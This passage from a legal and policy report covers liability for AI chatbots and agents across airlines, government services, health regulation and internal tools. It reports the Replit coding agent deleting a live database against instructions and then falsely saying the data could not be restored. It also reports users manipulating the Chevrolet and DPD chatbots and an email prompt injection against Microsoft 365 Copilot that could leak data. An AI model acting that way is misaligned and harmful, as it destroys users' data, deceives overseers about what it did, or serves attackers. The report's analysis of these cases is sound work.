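The customer would have had little to gain from a claim for misrepresentation, because the deposit had been refunded and there was probably no loss left to compensate. Only a binding contract would have entitled the customer to buy £8,000 of goods at a fifth of the price. The same distinction affects refunds. An airline bound by its assistant's promise must pay the full cash refund, while one liable only for misrepresentation owes what the customer lost by believing the promise.

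How the user prompted the chatbot may matter in other areas of law too. The Hamm court did not decide whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with loaded questions, because the questions about the two doctors were neutral. In a Munich copyright case, summarised by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the court held that responsibility for a language model's output can pass to a user who provokes it, but not when the prompts are simple. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable in England for misuse by a bad actor unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse.

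A homeowner in Utah did nothing of the sort. He explained to his warranty company's chatbot that his air conditioner needed replacing and asked whether he could have the maximum payout of $3,000. The chatbot agreed and, Moneywise reports, he was told several times that the money was on its way. It didn't come. He had asked a plain question about a payment that the company does make, through a channel the company provided for such questions, so his belief that the chatbot could approve it was far more reasonable than the British customer's. (A government body is usually harder to bind to a promise that nobody authorised.)

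### When the agent misleads an employee

If the airline's call-centre assistant drafts a false promise and the clerk deletes it, nobody outside the company has a claim. If the clerk acts on a wrong answer from the assistant and issues the same refund twice, the airline loses the money. Depending on the contract, it may recover some of that from the software's supplier, but it has no customer to compensate.

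The airline faces an outside claim when the clerk passes the error on to a customer. A caller who hears the false refund promise from a clerk can make much the same claim as a customer who reads it on the website, and may never learn that an AI wrote it. Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that an employer can be liable for an employee's negligent use of AI even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Having a person read the draft therefore does not remove the airline's liability for a wrong answer that gets through.

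The clerk's check may even make carelessness easier to prove. A court would hardly blame a customer for not comparing two pages of the airline's website, but it might well ask why a clerk with the booking and the fare rules on screen read out the draft without looking at either. An airline that gave its clerks twenty seconds per draft would have trouble arguing that their review was reasonable care.

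An employee who takes too much parental leave because the benefits bot misstated the entitlement is in a position closer to Moffatt's than to the clerk's. The employee loses their own pay, and the wrong answer came from the company's official source on its policy.

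## When citizens rely on a government's chatbot

A taxpayer who asks a tax agency's chatbot about a deadline is going to the official source, as Moffatt did with Air Canada, but is usually in a weaker position. Unlike an airline passenger, the taxpayer cannot switch to a competitor. The answers often concern legal duties, so a person who follows a wrong answer may face a penalty as well as a loss. As Blank and Osofsky (2025) point out in *Automated Legal Guidance*, many US federal agencies must both explain and enforce the law, so the agency whose chatbot misled someone may also impose the penalty. In the United States, that person also has much less chance of compensation than a misled customer does.

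### The rule on wrong official advice

In 1945 a local committee acting for the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation, a government insurer, told farmers in Idaho that the corporation could insure their entire wheat crop. The corporation's regulations excluded most of it, because the farmers had reseeded land already sown with winter wheat. Drought destroyed most of the crop and the corporation refused to pay. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the committee, and assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. It still ruled for the government by five votes to four, because the regulations had appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and so bound everyone whether or not they had read them. Justice Jackson, dissenting, called it "an absurdity" to hold that every farmer knows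 what the Federal Register contains.

Reasonable reliance, which won Moffatt's case, therefore did not help the farmers. Nor did it help Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder who asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The staff told him a rule that Congress had already changed and gave him an out-of-date form. He took on extra work as a school bus driver, exceeded the new limit and lost six months' pension, worth $3,993. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only if Congress has authorised them, so an official's mistake cannot create a right to payment. The Court left open whether wrong advice could ever bind the government in a case that did not involve public money.

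The Court also feared that agencies liable for their staff's statements would give less free advice, and that poorer people would lose the most. An agency that had to pay for every mistake by a free chatbot might well switch it off. But that does not explain why the few people the chatbot misleads should bear all the losses from its mistakes when everyone else benefits from it.

A negligence claim is unlikely to get around the rule. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government over its employees' negligence, excludes claims arising out of misrepresentation.

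English law is more generous in principle. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, a court can stop a public body from breaking a clear promise if doing so would be unfair enough to amount to an abuse of power. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that a severely disabled woman could live in a particular home for life. But under *MFK Underwriting* (1990), taxpayers can rely on an answer from the tax authority only if they told it all the relevant facts and the answer was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". Courts also will not normally order a public body to do something it has no legal power to do.

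Few chatbot users would meet those conditions. People who type a one-line question rarely disclose everything relevant, and an answer that comes with a link and advice to check the official guidance is a qualified one.

### The same sentence from an airline and a tax agency

Suppose an airline's chatbot and a US tax agency's chatbot both answer a question with "You have four years to claim your refund." The airline's real limit is one year, and the limit for federal income tax is generally three years from when the taxpayer filed the return. The passenger and the taxpayer each wait three and a half years to claim, and both are refused.

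The airline wrote its own time limit and can waive it. If it won't, the passenger can argue, as Moffatt did, that the airline carelessly misstated its rule and that this cost them the refund. The tax agency cannot waive its limit, because Congress set it. In *United States v. Brockamp* (1997), the Supreme Court refused to let courts extend the limit even for taxpayers whose mental disabilities had delayed their claims. Congress later made an exception for serious disability, but not for wrong advice. A British taxpayer would face a similar obstacle, because an Act of Parliament sets the time limit there.

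If the error had instead led the American taxpayer to pay too little, the tax would still be due. Federal law cancels penalties that result from wrong written advice by an "officer or employee" of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but a chatbot may not count as either. An airline can reduce the harm from a wrong answer by honouring it. A tax agency often can't, so it depends more on preventing errors and on helping people notice them.

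### Simple answers to complicated law

US agencies were automating legal guidance well before they had language models like those behind ChatGPT. Blank and Osofsky studied these tools from 2019 to 2023, supported from 2021 by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. They reviewed the tools of every federal agency and interviewed the technology experts and lawyers responsible for them. They mainly criticise the tools for presenting complicated law as though it were simple, a practice they call "simplexity". People like simple answers and agencies can produce them cheaply, but an answer that leaves out an exception is wrong for anyone to whom the exception applies, and people who pay an adviser are more likely to hear about the exception.

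The recommendation that followed, ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), warns that people may rely too much on guidance that seems personal. It asks agencies to keep other ways of accessing the law available and to let users obtain a dated written record of what the tool told them. It also asks agencies to consider whether good-faith reliance on the tool should be a defence against a penalty, and to publicise their decision. Such a defence would soften the American rule without conflicting with *Richmond*, because waiving a penalty doesn't require an agency to pay out money that Congress hasn't authorised.

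ACUS adopted the recommendation five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the written record has become more important since. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that draws on more than 29,000 official sources. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the chatbot's answers changed during the launch event. The chatbot first answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election, then declined to answer questions about that election because they were political. Someone who acts on an answer about benefits may likewise get a different answer a week later, and will need a copy of the first to prove what it said.

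*The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that America.gov only provides information for now and advises visitors to double-check anything important. From 2027, people should be able to use it to complete forms and applications. A mistake could then go into an official filing before the applicant checks it against another source.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023 New York City released a chatbot to help business owners check the city's rules. The news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that it told business owners to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that the chatbot's answers would have led employers to take a cut of their workers' tips. The chatbot also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and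 told businesses they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. Following these answers would have hurt the business owners who asked, as well as workers and tenants who never saw the conversation.

Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had mentioned the Air Canada case on a panel about the tool. "That can't happen to government," Kim said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), because the city could not risk losing people's trust even once. The city did face less legal risk than Air Canada. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), a developer had put up a 31-storey building under a permit that the city issued after misreading its own zoning map. New York's highest court let the city revoke the permit for the top 12 floors. A restaurant owner who relied on the chatbot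 would have had an even weaker claim than the developer, who at least had a permit.

Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot and promised to fix it. The city improved some answers, apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take, and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. But the city had built the chatbot to help business owners find out what the law required, so it was now telling them not to rely on the chatbot for that purpose.

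The chatbot stayed online for nearly two more years. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down. The chatbot's cost was small next to the $100 million the city had spent on MyCity, the wider digital programme that included it. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had managed that programme poorly.

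### GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, moved more slowly. Its first three phases of testing were internal, according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), and officials from across government tried to make the chatbot misbehave. GDS then tested it with a dozen users before inviting 1,000.

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) describes the two public pilots that followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, and accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. An answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content, and many of the failures were incomplete rather than false.

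During the web pilot, the chatbot sometimes failed to answer ambiguous questions. GDS then had it ask clarifying questions, which should also help people who leave out something important, as many did in the Oxford trial. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to those answers, then out of 100 such questions the chatbot would answer about 79 accurately and nine inaccurately, and leave 12 unanswered.

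GDS also limited what the chatbot does. It uses only guidance published on GOV.UK, links to its sources and is not meant to give advice. It has no access to anyone's records, although some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see theirs. GDS plans to let the chatbot pass users to departments' support staff, but it could not do so when the pilots ended.

GOV.UK Chat was added to the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service (GDS), 2026) reports that by then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and that performance had matched the recent pilot. At the pilot's rates, roughly 1,300 answers would have fallen short in those seven weeks if every question was within scope. Use could grow quickly, since *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports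 that the app had 563,000 registered users in May, though they must opt in to the chatbot. GDS's guide to the app still listed the chatbot in August.

An average accuracy of 90% gives little idea of how serious the errors are. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works to improve the tax system for people who can't afford an adviser, asked the chatbot some common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports a good answer about bank interest but a serious mistake about capital gains tax. The chatbot said none would be due on a house given to a sister, but tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. If the house was a second home that had gained £100,000, a higher-rate taxpayer could owe more than £20,000, with no sale proceeds to pay it from.

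Another answer was a clear case of simplexity. LITRG asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay the winter fuel payment, a heating subsidy that pensioners with incomes above £35,000 must return. The chatbot began with a confident no. That is right only if the pensioner has no more than £2,000 of other income, and the chatbot suggested checking total income only further down. A pensioner who stopped at the first line would be misled, and the later advice would probably defeat any claim of legitimate expectation.

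LITRG found the chatbot less accurate on tax than GDS found it overall, but LITRG's sample was much smaller. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot does not use the manuals of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, which cover the rules in more detail than the public guidance. This may partly explain the lower accuracy. LITRG reminds taxpayers that they remain responsible for complying with the rules, and advises them to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers.

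### An adviser between the AI and the citizen

Caddy is an AI assistant for Citizens Advice advisers. A supervisor and then an adviser read each answer first, so the client never has to judge the AI's answer. Caddy drafts its answers from sources such as GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own reference material, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025).

It is hard to compare the 80% of Caddy's responses that were good enough to pass on unrevised with GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy, because different people judged different questions by different standards. Comparing what happens to poor answers is more useful, because a supervisor can correct or reject Caddy's drafts, while GOV.UK Chat's answers go straight to the person who asked. Caddy also gives worse answers to vague questions, according to Stanford Law School, but an adviser can ask the client for the missing facts and try again.

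The main drawback is the time it takes supervisors. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves instead of waiting for a supervisor, and the developers were considering this for experienced staff. That would remove one of the two checks, though a trained adviser would still read each answer before the client heard it.

Caddy may nevertheless save time overall. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025) reports that the average call at the Citizens Advice offices in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford fell from eight minutes to four during a trial. A four-minute average is hard to reconcile with Caddy taking about four minutes per response, so advisers may have used it in only some calls. If the figure is right, the same advisers could take up to twice as many calls, though the time supervisors spend on reviews would offset some of the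 saving. After Caddy was first used in six local offices, its developers planned pilots in several government departments, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*.

### A chatbot or an unanswered phone

Governments can't put a trained adviser on every enquiry. The UK government receives more than 100,000 helpline calls a day, according to LITRG, and many callers never get through. In 2023–24 HMRC answered about 66% of attempts to speak to an adviser, against a target of 85%. In the US, IRS employees answered only 13% of some 173 million calls in the 2022 fiscal year, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the agency, although service improved after Congress provided more money. For someone who can't get through, an answer that is right nine times in ten may be much better than no answer.

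Whether GOV.UK Chat does more good than a phone line depends on how much harm its faulty answers do. Suppose 100 people have a question within the chatbot's scope, and everyone who gets through by phone receives the right answer. If 66 of them get through, the phone line gives 66 right answers, while the chatbot gives about 79 right answers and nine faulty ones. The chatbot does more good overall unless the average faulty answer does over 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good (13 extra right answers divided by nine faulty ones). If only 13 callers get through, the threshold is about seven times.

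The calculation favours the phone line by ignoring mistakes made by staff, like the one Richmond discovered, but it also undercounts the line's benefits by ignoring people who call back and get through. The result also depends on the question. A wrong answer about booking a campsite probably does little harm, while the one about giving a house to a sister could easily exceed either threshold.

Many people who can't get through to the government will ask a commercial chatbot instead. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, so withdrawing it could leave some of these people worse off.

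A government can also offer both a chatbot and a phone line. If a chatbot handles the campsite questions, staff have more time for the taxpayer with the house. The order that requires US agencies to connect their services to America.gov also keeps phone, mail and walk-in service, according to Kniep (2026), in *America.gov Is Live. Here's What It Can (and Can't) Do*. But a phone line can stay open without enough staff to answer it. GOV.UK Chat is partly meant to reduce demand on helplines. If the government cut helpline staff faster than demand fell, the taxpayer with the house would find it harder to reach someone who knows the exceptions.

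## Manipulators, vulnerable users and the wider powers of internal agents

Open access exposes public-facing agents to manipulators, children and people in distress. Internal agents sometimes deal with such people too, contrary to another assumption behind the argument for different safeguards, and they often control far more money and data.

### People who want the agent to misbehave

In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, found that its chatbot would discuss almost anything. One of them, Chris Bakke, got it to agree to sell him a new SUV for a dollar and to call the offer legally binding, though he didn't get the car. A month later, Ashley Beauchamp, a British customer trying to trace a missing parcel, persuaded the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless DPD was. DPD blamed a system update and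 switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

Neither company suffered much beyond embarrassment. But these cases, like the 80% discount that Hinojosa discusses, show that a high detection rate protects the deployer only if the readers who spot errors don't want to exploit them. Bakke, for example, could see as well as any clerk that a dollar was the wrong price.

Manipulators also make errors more common. An error rate of 1% is an average over ordinary questions, but a manipulator looks for questions the agent gets wrong and can keep trying. If a trick works one time in 1,000, someone who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000). Anyone who succeeds can post the conversation online, as Bakke and Beauchamp did, and others can copy it. A clerk who tried the same thing on the call-centre assistant would do so under their own name and could lose their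 job.

People who want other customers' data are a more serious problem than people who want a funny screenshot. In 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, examined McHire, a recruitment site where a chatbot called Olivia screens applicants for jobs at McDonald's restaurants. Weak security gave them access to a system with as many as 64 million applicant records, including names, contact details and chats. They looked at only a handful of records and told Olivia's maker, Paradox.ai, which fixed the problem. The weakness was in the administration system behind the chatbot, so a model that couldn't be tricked would not have prevented the breach.

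### Children and people in distress

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people a week. The share among an airline's customers is surely much lower, but any company that sells bereavement fares will hear from grieving customers. Moffatt, for example, asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares on the day Moffatt's grandmother died.

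Most lawsuits over harm to chatbot users concern general assistants and companion chatbots, which talk with people about personal matters, sometimes for months. Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide in 2024 after conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, which hosted the chatbot, and Google, which had licensed some of Character.AI's technology. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in principle to settle this case and several others, without disclosing the terms. The court filings contain no admission of liability.

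According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The parties agreed to settle before any trial, without resolving whether the chatbot was to blame. Character.AI had already announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters.

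The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They alleged that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it.

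That history could weaken the parents' claim that ChatGPT caused the death. The 100 referrals help OpenAI less clearly, because they also suggest that the system detected the danger many times while the conversations continued. A person who heard the same thing even twice would probably have got help. No court has yet decided in this case whether the law required OpenAI to do anything similar.

*Raine* is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion behind it, which discussed eight of the 12 cases. Five of the eight involved deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Even a perfect age check would have identified only two of them as minors. The proceeding was still at an early stage in August 2026, when the judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side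 (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

More cases have followed. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, announced a suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. It says he had no history of mental health problems. Two other plaintiffs say that months of conversations with ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which they are recovering. These accounts come only from the plaintiffs' side, but if the description of Habib is right, a deployer can't rely on knowing in advance which users are vulnerable and has to respond to what they write.

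Some of the alleged harm looks more like the over-reliance seen in the experiments with patients. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her seizure medication. Other cases concern people who took no part in the conversation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Separate state and federal lawsuits concern whether ChatGPT contributed to her death and to his, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the case about Soelberg's suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

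State governments have mostly taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and encouraging dependence through flattery and imitated emotion. It is probably easier to prove that a company made misleading statements than that its chatbot caused a particular death. Texas has sued over harmful advice and addictiveness to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), and Oregon sued over child safety in November (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*), bringing the total to at least 11 states.

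Unlike a companion chatbot, an airline's refund assistant has little need to remember a customer's troubles or keep anyone talking. If it declines everything beyond fares and bookings, it avoids most of what these plaintiffs complain about. But when a customer asking about a cancelled flight mentions suicide, the assistant needs a better response than saying it only handles bookings.

Employees can be in distress too, and may tell a benefits bot something they haven't told a manager. But their employer knows who they are and can contact them, and nearly all of them are adults. The airline's website assistant may be talking to a 13-year-old whom the airline can't identify or contact.

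### What an internal agent can reach

The main objection to focusing on the public is that internal agents can do more damage. Organisations give internal agents access to databases, payments and code because only staff are supposed to use them. An internal agent with the wrong instructions can empty an account, which is more serious than the embarrassment of a website assistant swearing at a customer.

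On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of its AI tools was involved. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for the wallets that hold Binance's cryptocurrency downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced the engineer's computer, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets. In September, they used a fake job interview to get malware onto another engineer's computer.

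On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and began emptying the wallets. By 3 November about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance had promised to cover all customer losses. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denied the accusation.

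The importance of the AI tool is disputed. The headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blames employees for "vibe coding", or writing software by telling an AI what to build. The engineer in June had been trying to install an AI coding tool, but the infection came from a malicious advertisement that could have caught someone installing any popular program. Binance detected the infection.

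Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gives AI a smaller role. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that the use of the victim's own AI was new, but that the rest of the attack relied on familiar methods such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said of those steps. Segal has a commercial interest in how companies understand such attacks, because Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, but his list broadly matches Binance's account. He doesn't establish how far the attackers would have got without the AI tool. If they could have reached the two developers' systems another way, the tool may only have saved them time.

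Having an employee read the tool's output would not have protected Binance, because the attackers were using an employee's computer. That safeguard depends on the employee being the person at the keyboard.

An internal agent can also cause damage when nobody is attacking it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. Although he had told it to make no further changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered it, so the lasting loss was mostly time and confidence. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

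Lemkin was watching closely and noticed the problem quickly, but the database was already gone. When an agent acts without waiting for approval, the person overseeing it finds out what it did only afterwards. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person intervened, but an agent can delete a database in one step.

In the airline example, if each of the 900 wrong answers that the public doesn't catch every month cost $500, the airline would lose $450,000 a month, or $5.4 million a year. By 3 November, nobody had frozen or intercepted about $3.45 billion of the money stolen from Binance, which would equal more than 600 years of those losses. Even if the AI tool accounted for only 1% of that sum, it would equal over six years of them. One record-breaking theft doesn't show how often such thefts happen, and most internal agents can't reach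 anything like that much money. But a deployer that concentrates on its website because most of its errors occur there could overlook the agent that can cause its largest loss.

### Internal work that reaches outsiders

Internal agents can also harm people outside the organisation through the documents that staff write with them. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on a system that automates penalties for people on unemployment benefits. The report cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that the team had used a language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte did not say that the model had caused the errors.

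Deloitte's consultants and the government department both had the chance to read the report before the public did. Rudge caught the problem because he knew the field and recognised that a colleague would not have written a book attributed to her. A reader without that knowledge would have seen a report with Deloitte's name on it and no warning that an AI had helped to write it.

In a 2025 California court dispute with the insurer State Farm, a lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to lawyers at another firm, who used it to write the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the matter for the court, said the brief had half-persuaded him until he looked up the cases. He found that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cases didn't exist. He ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

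Each lawyer who received the text may have assumed that the previous one had checked it. Unlike a clerk who knows that the draft on the screen came from software, the lawyers at the second firm got theirs from a colleague. Only Wilner, the last reader, checked it.

### Access and powers

Who can send an agent messages and what it can access are therefore better guides to how dangerous it is than the label "internal".

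People who cannot log in to an agent may still be able to send it text. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. An outsider could have sent an email whose text caused the assistant to leak internal data, even if the employee never opened the message. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers. An airline's call-centre assistant that reads passengers' emails is exposed in the same way, because any passenger can send it text even though only clerks can log in.

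| | It can reach little | It can reach a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Only staff can address it** | An assistant that looks up fare rules for clerks. The main risk is a wrong answer that a clerk passes on. | An assistant that opens every booking and issues payments for clerks. The main risks are a destructive mistake and a stolen login. |
| **Strangers can address it** | A website assistant that explains fares and opens only the customer's own booking. The main risks are misled customers, manipulation and a poor response to someone in distress. | A website assistant that opens every booking and issues payments. It has all the risks in the other three cells, and any stranger can try to trigger the most expensive ones. |

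The risks in the bottom-right cell multiply, because the harm depends on both how many attacks succeed and how much damage each one can do. Suppose strangers make 20,000 attempts a month to misuse the website assistant and one in 10,000 works. If the assistant can only give away a $300 voucher, the two successes cost the airline $600. If it can refund up to $5,000 to any bank card, they could cost $10,000, and if it can export the passenger list, a single success could expose everyone on it. The airline can't keep all strangers out without also shutting out customers, so the practical way to reduce the danger is to limit what the assistant can access.

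Drift, a chat agent from Salesloft, came close to this combination. Businesses put it on their websites to talk to potential buyers, and many connected it to their customer databases. In August 2025 attackers stole the digital keys to those connections and used them to copy data. Google's security researchers said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. As with McHire, the attackers didn't need to trick the chatbot. The stolen keys gave access to far more of each customer database than a conversation with one website visitor required.

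## How sector rules separate professional from public audiences

European law lets a drug company advertise a prescription medicine to doctors but not to patients. Regulators in health care and finance drew distinctions like this long before anyone deployed an AI agent, and they now apply some of them to AI. The rules depend on the premise that professionals can check what they read and the public mostly can't, and the argument for different safeguards depends on much the same premise.

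### The FDA's four criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four criteria that the software must meet:

1. It is not intended to analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
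2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so not rely primarily on the software.

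Suppose a developer writes a function that takes a person's symptoms, temperature and latest blood-test results and lists possible causes, most likely first. The developer sells one version to doctors and another to patients, and both give the same list.

Both versions meet the first criterion, because the user types in the symptoms, and a single test result counts as information, not a signal. They would fail it if the function analysed a photo of a rash or a stream of readings from a glucose monitor. Both versions also meet the second criterion.

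The two versions first differ on the third criterion. The doctors' version meets it by giving a health professional a list of possibilities to consider, which the FDA accepts as a recommendation. It can also meet the fourth, and so be exempt, if it is not meant for urgent decisions and tells doctors enough about its data, method and limits. The patients' version fails both criteria because its reader is not a health professional, so it is a device.

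None of the criteria sets a minimum accuracy. A version for doctors that put the right cause first 60% of the time could be exempt, while a version for patients that did so 95% of the time would still be a device. The FDA does recommend telling doctors how the software performed in validation studies, so that they can judge how much to trust it.

Even so, the patients' version may reach the market without the FDA's approval. The FDA says its existing policies on software for patients still apply, and under some of them it does not enforce the device rules for functions it considers low-risk. The 2022 version of its policy on medical apps listed two similar functions. One turns a checklist of common symptoms into a list of possible conditions, with advice on when to see a doctor, and the other uses a questionnaire to recommend a type of health-care facility.

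In some of Ramaswamy and colleagues' emergency cases, ChatGPT Health chose the wrong kind of care. The FDA's list describes apps that work through a checklist or questionnaire, and the agency may take a different view of a chatbot that can discuss anything. The agency could also change its enforcement policy fairly easily, but withdrawing the exemption from a doctors' version requires a formal order and a finding that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

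A developer may also avoid these questions by saying that a product has no medical purpose. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, although people evidently ask it about both. The FDA can look beyond such a statement to how a company promotes its product. Some patient software clearly has a medical purpose. For example, the FDA intends to oversee software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose before a meal.

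### The review that the exemption assumes

The fourth criterion relies on doctors adequately reviewing the basis for a recommendation when they can. The FDA recognises that automation bias makes this less likely, and that the bias gets worse when people have no time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, so a sepsis alarm counts as a device even if only clinicians see it.

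The law firm Cooley considers this position controversial. Its *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* points out that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the FDA's only citation on automation bias is a 2004 article. More recent experiments support the FDA's concern but also suggest that excluding urgent decisions does not go far enough. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had more than 12 minutes for each case. Diagnosing a written case at that pace resembles the work for which the exemption allows software.

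The FDA expects tools to give doctors more than a recommendation. In one of its examples, a tool ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. The tool counts as a device because it doesn't give doctors the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. Such requirements probably help, since Blanchard and colleagues' review linked source citations to less reliance on incorrect answers. But a developer meets the criterion by supplying the material, whether or not doctors read it. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations, but it doesn't ask them to plant errors and count how many the doctors catch.

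The FDA has also relaxed one of its earlier conditions. According to Cooley, its position in 2022 was that exempt software had to offer more than one recommendation. It now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, wrong advice was more persuasive as a list, although a list might seem safer because it invites the doctor to compare options. This finding is weak evidence for the new policy, but there is little evidence for the old one either.

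Another difficulty is that the exemption depends on a licence rather than skill. The FDA counts anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide health care, including pharmacists, social workers and technologists. A doctor in the first year of practice counts the same as a specialist with 20 years' experience, although seniority made a large difference in the mammography experiment.

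### AI therapists and borrowed titles

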